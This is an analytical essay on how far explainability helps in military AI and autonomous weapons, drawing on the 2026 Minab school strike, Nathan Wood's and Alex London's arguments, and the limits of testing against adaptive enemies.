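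The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The recommendation has no legal force. It concerns a weapon's effects, so a well-tested weapon might be acceptable even if nobody can interpret its weights, and readable code might not be enough if the commander could not foresee what the weapon would hit.

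Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The UN aimed to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that it had not done so, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. No such treaty appears to be in force as of December 2026, but the general law of war still applies to these weapons.

### Four uses for an explanation

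| Who needs it | What they want to know | What usually answers it | Does it require the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator about to fire | Should I trust this label? | Sensor data, and situations where the model is known to fail | Rarely |
| A lawyer reviewing a weapon | Would using it be legal in the conditions it is meant for? | Test results and limits on its use | Rarely |
| An investigator after a failure | What happened, and who was responsible? | Recordings, software versions, orders and data sources | Sometimes |
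| An engineer making a repair | What should change? | The conditions that cause the failure, and the training data | Sometimes |

An operator has the least time to understand an explanation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A recommendation can fail because the controller doesn't understand it or takes too long to understand it. If this keeps happening, controllers may start to ignore the AI or follow its advice without understanding it. An air-defence operator could react in the same two ways, and a longer explanation could increase the time needed to understand a recommendation.

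Lawyers reviewing a weapon need to know how it will behave. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The US has not ratified the protocol, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. If a model mistakes ambulances for military trucks in the rain, a lawyer can forbid its use in the rain without knowing which weights cause the mistake.

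Investigators and engineers are more likely to need to look inside the network. They can often find the conditions that cause a failure by experiment, but they have to look inside if experiments don't reveal a pattern or if they want to edit particular weights. The methods for doing this are still unreliable.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, puts the number of dead at 165, most of them girls between 7 and 12. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to outdated information in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the school as a military facility. According to Santoro, the listing had been wrong for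 at least ten years.

Kane and Chaudhry report that the US military used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. It is unclear whether the software played any part in choosing the school.

If the software did recommend the building, a completely accurate explanation might have been that the database listed it as a military facility. An officer who read this would have had no reason to object, unless the explanation also showed how old the entry was. The useful information would have been where the data came from and when someone last checked it, which people could have found out without examining the model's weights.

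To fix the error, analysts would have had to correct the entry and look for other old ones. Retraining the model would not have helped. Neither would making the software repeatable, because it would have produced the same wrong target from the same wrong entry every time.

Santoro argues that a person using the database would have made the same mistake. That is true of someone who relied on the database alone, but he also reports that the school had long been clearly separate from the neighbouring military compound, so someone who checked recent images might have noticed the mistake. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, spending half an hour on each would take about 21 people working around the clock.

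He contrasts Minab with a failure that researchers have warned about, in which fighters illegally use one civilian vehicle and a targeting system then treats all similar vehicles as military. The original observation is correct, but the system draws the wrong conclusion from it. Engineers would need to find out what the model had learned, so an explanation of the model would matter much more than at Minab.

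Bad data is harder to separate from a bad system than Santoro suggests. Software that gives the same weight to a ten-year-old record as to a new one has a design fault, which engineers could correct by making the software flag old entries.

It is also uncertain whether Directive 3000.09 would apply to such software. The directive covers weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that plans operations would fit.

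### Wood's case against relying on explanations

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks armed forces overestimate how much explanations will help the people who use weapons. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he starts from the fact that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and some guns that defend ships identify threats mainly by their speed and direction. The people who deploy these weapons need to predict when they will and won't work, but don't need to be able to explain each decision the weapons make.

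Some newer weapons do contain models that nobody can fully interpret. Wood gives several reasons to doubt that explanations would help during a mission:

- If nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody can read the explanation.
- Before the mission, the weapon could only list everything that might affect its decisions, and the list would be too long to be useful.
- If someone is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read.
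- Commanders may assume that anyone can operate a weapon that explains itself, and give operators less training.

Wood would rather pair each system with a person who knows it well, as a dog is paired with its handler. He can distinguish six ways in which his dog, Buddy, sniffs, and can tell from these what Buddy is about to do, even though nobody can read the dog's mind. A stranger with a written description of all six would be much worse at predicting Buddy's behaviour.

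Wood also discusses the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor display and bad communication, and does not think an explainable system would have prevented the shootdown.

Wood also doubts that determinism solves the problem. Even if a program always responds to the same input in the same way, its users can't know exactly what it will do on a mission because they don't know what it will encounter. He thinks they should instead be able to predict how it would respond to a given situation.

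Wood still thinks that explanations are almost certain to help designers and troubleshooters fix errors, and that these people should have them wherever possible.

He sees too little risk of targeting mistakes between fighter jets, so he does not think it matters much if their AI pilots are opaque. A model could label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the safety trips on the X-62A test aircraft would not have caught that mistake.

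The comparison with dogs also fails when engineers retrain a model, because its behavior may change suddenly in a way a dog's does not. People in Bansal and colleagues' game did worse when an update changed the kinds of mistakes their AI adviser made. If the US military reprograms its weapons as quickly as it wants to, handlers will have to keep relearning how they behave. However, unlike dogs, copies of a frozen model all behave the same way, so a handler's experience with one drone applies to thousands of others.

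### Does medicine show that testing is enough?

The philosopher Alex London made a similar argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because they work. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing account of how a treatment works is a poor substitute for testing it. He thinks hospitals should care more about whether an AI system is accurate and reliable at a clearly defined task than about whether they can explain it.

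If this is right, an armed force could retrain a faulty model, test the new version thoroughly and use it without explaining the original error. The argument is convincing for a weapon whose targets and surroundings change slowly, but weaker in a war against an opponent who adapts.

Weapons testers cannot assume that future conditions will resemble those in their tests, whereas a drug trial is informative because future patients will probably resemble those in the trial. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new command for autonomous weapons in September 2026 (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). He also said the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare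 Command*. He was arguing for faster purchasing, but such rapid change also makes test results go out of date.

Suppose an air-defence unit meets 20 drones a day, and the enemy changes its drones every 60 days. To show that a corrected model misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 drones, the unit would need 2,995 encounters without a misidentification, which would take 150 days. It would have only 1,200 encounters before the enemy's drones changed. If the model misidentified none of them, that would be enough to show an error rate below about 1 in 400.

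An enemy can also look for a rare mistake that the tests missed, and then recreate the conditions that cause it in every attack. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) points out that an input altered to fool one network often fools others that do similar tasks, even if they were trained on different data. Retraining may therefore not remove the weakness, and a second network may not work as a backup.

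Good data are also scarce. A hospital can record what happened to thousands of patients, but armed forces may have only a few recordings of an enemy's newest aircraft, and after a strike they may never find out what they hit. Exercises and simulations can produce more data, but only about tactics that somebody has thought of.

These problems make explanations more valuable to engineers, provided the explanations are correct. If engineers know that a model recognises hostile drones mainly by the sound of their engines, they can predict that it will miss drones with quieter engines, and test this before the enemy does. With test results alone, they would have to guess which changes to the drones to test.

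Finding an explanation also takes time, which a unit under attack may not have. Engineers may have to restrict or retrain a model first and investigate afterwards. But an investigation can be quick. The YFQ-42A drone flew again 44 days after its crash, once reviewers had traced the cause. Wood expects explanations to make troubleshooting faster. If they do, an army that needs to correct its weapons quickly has more reason to want them.
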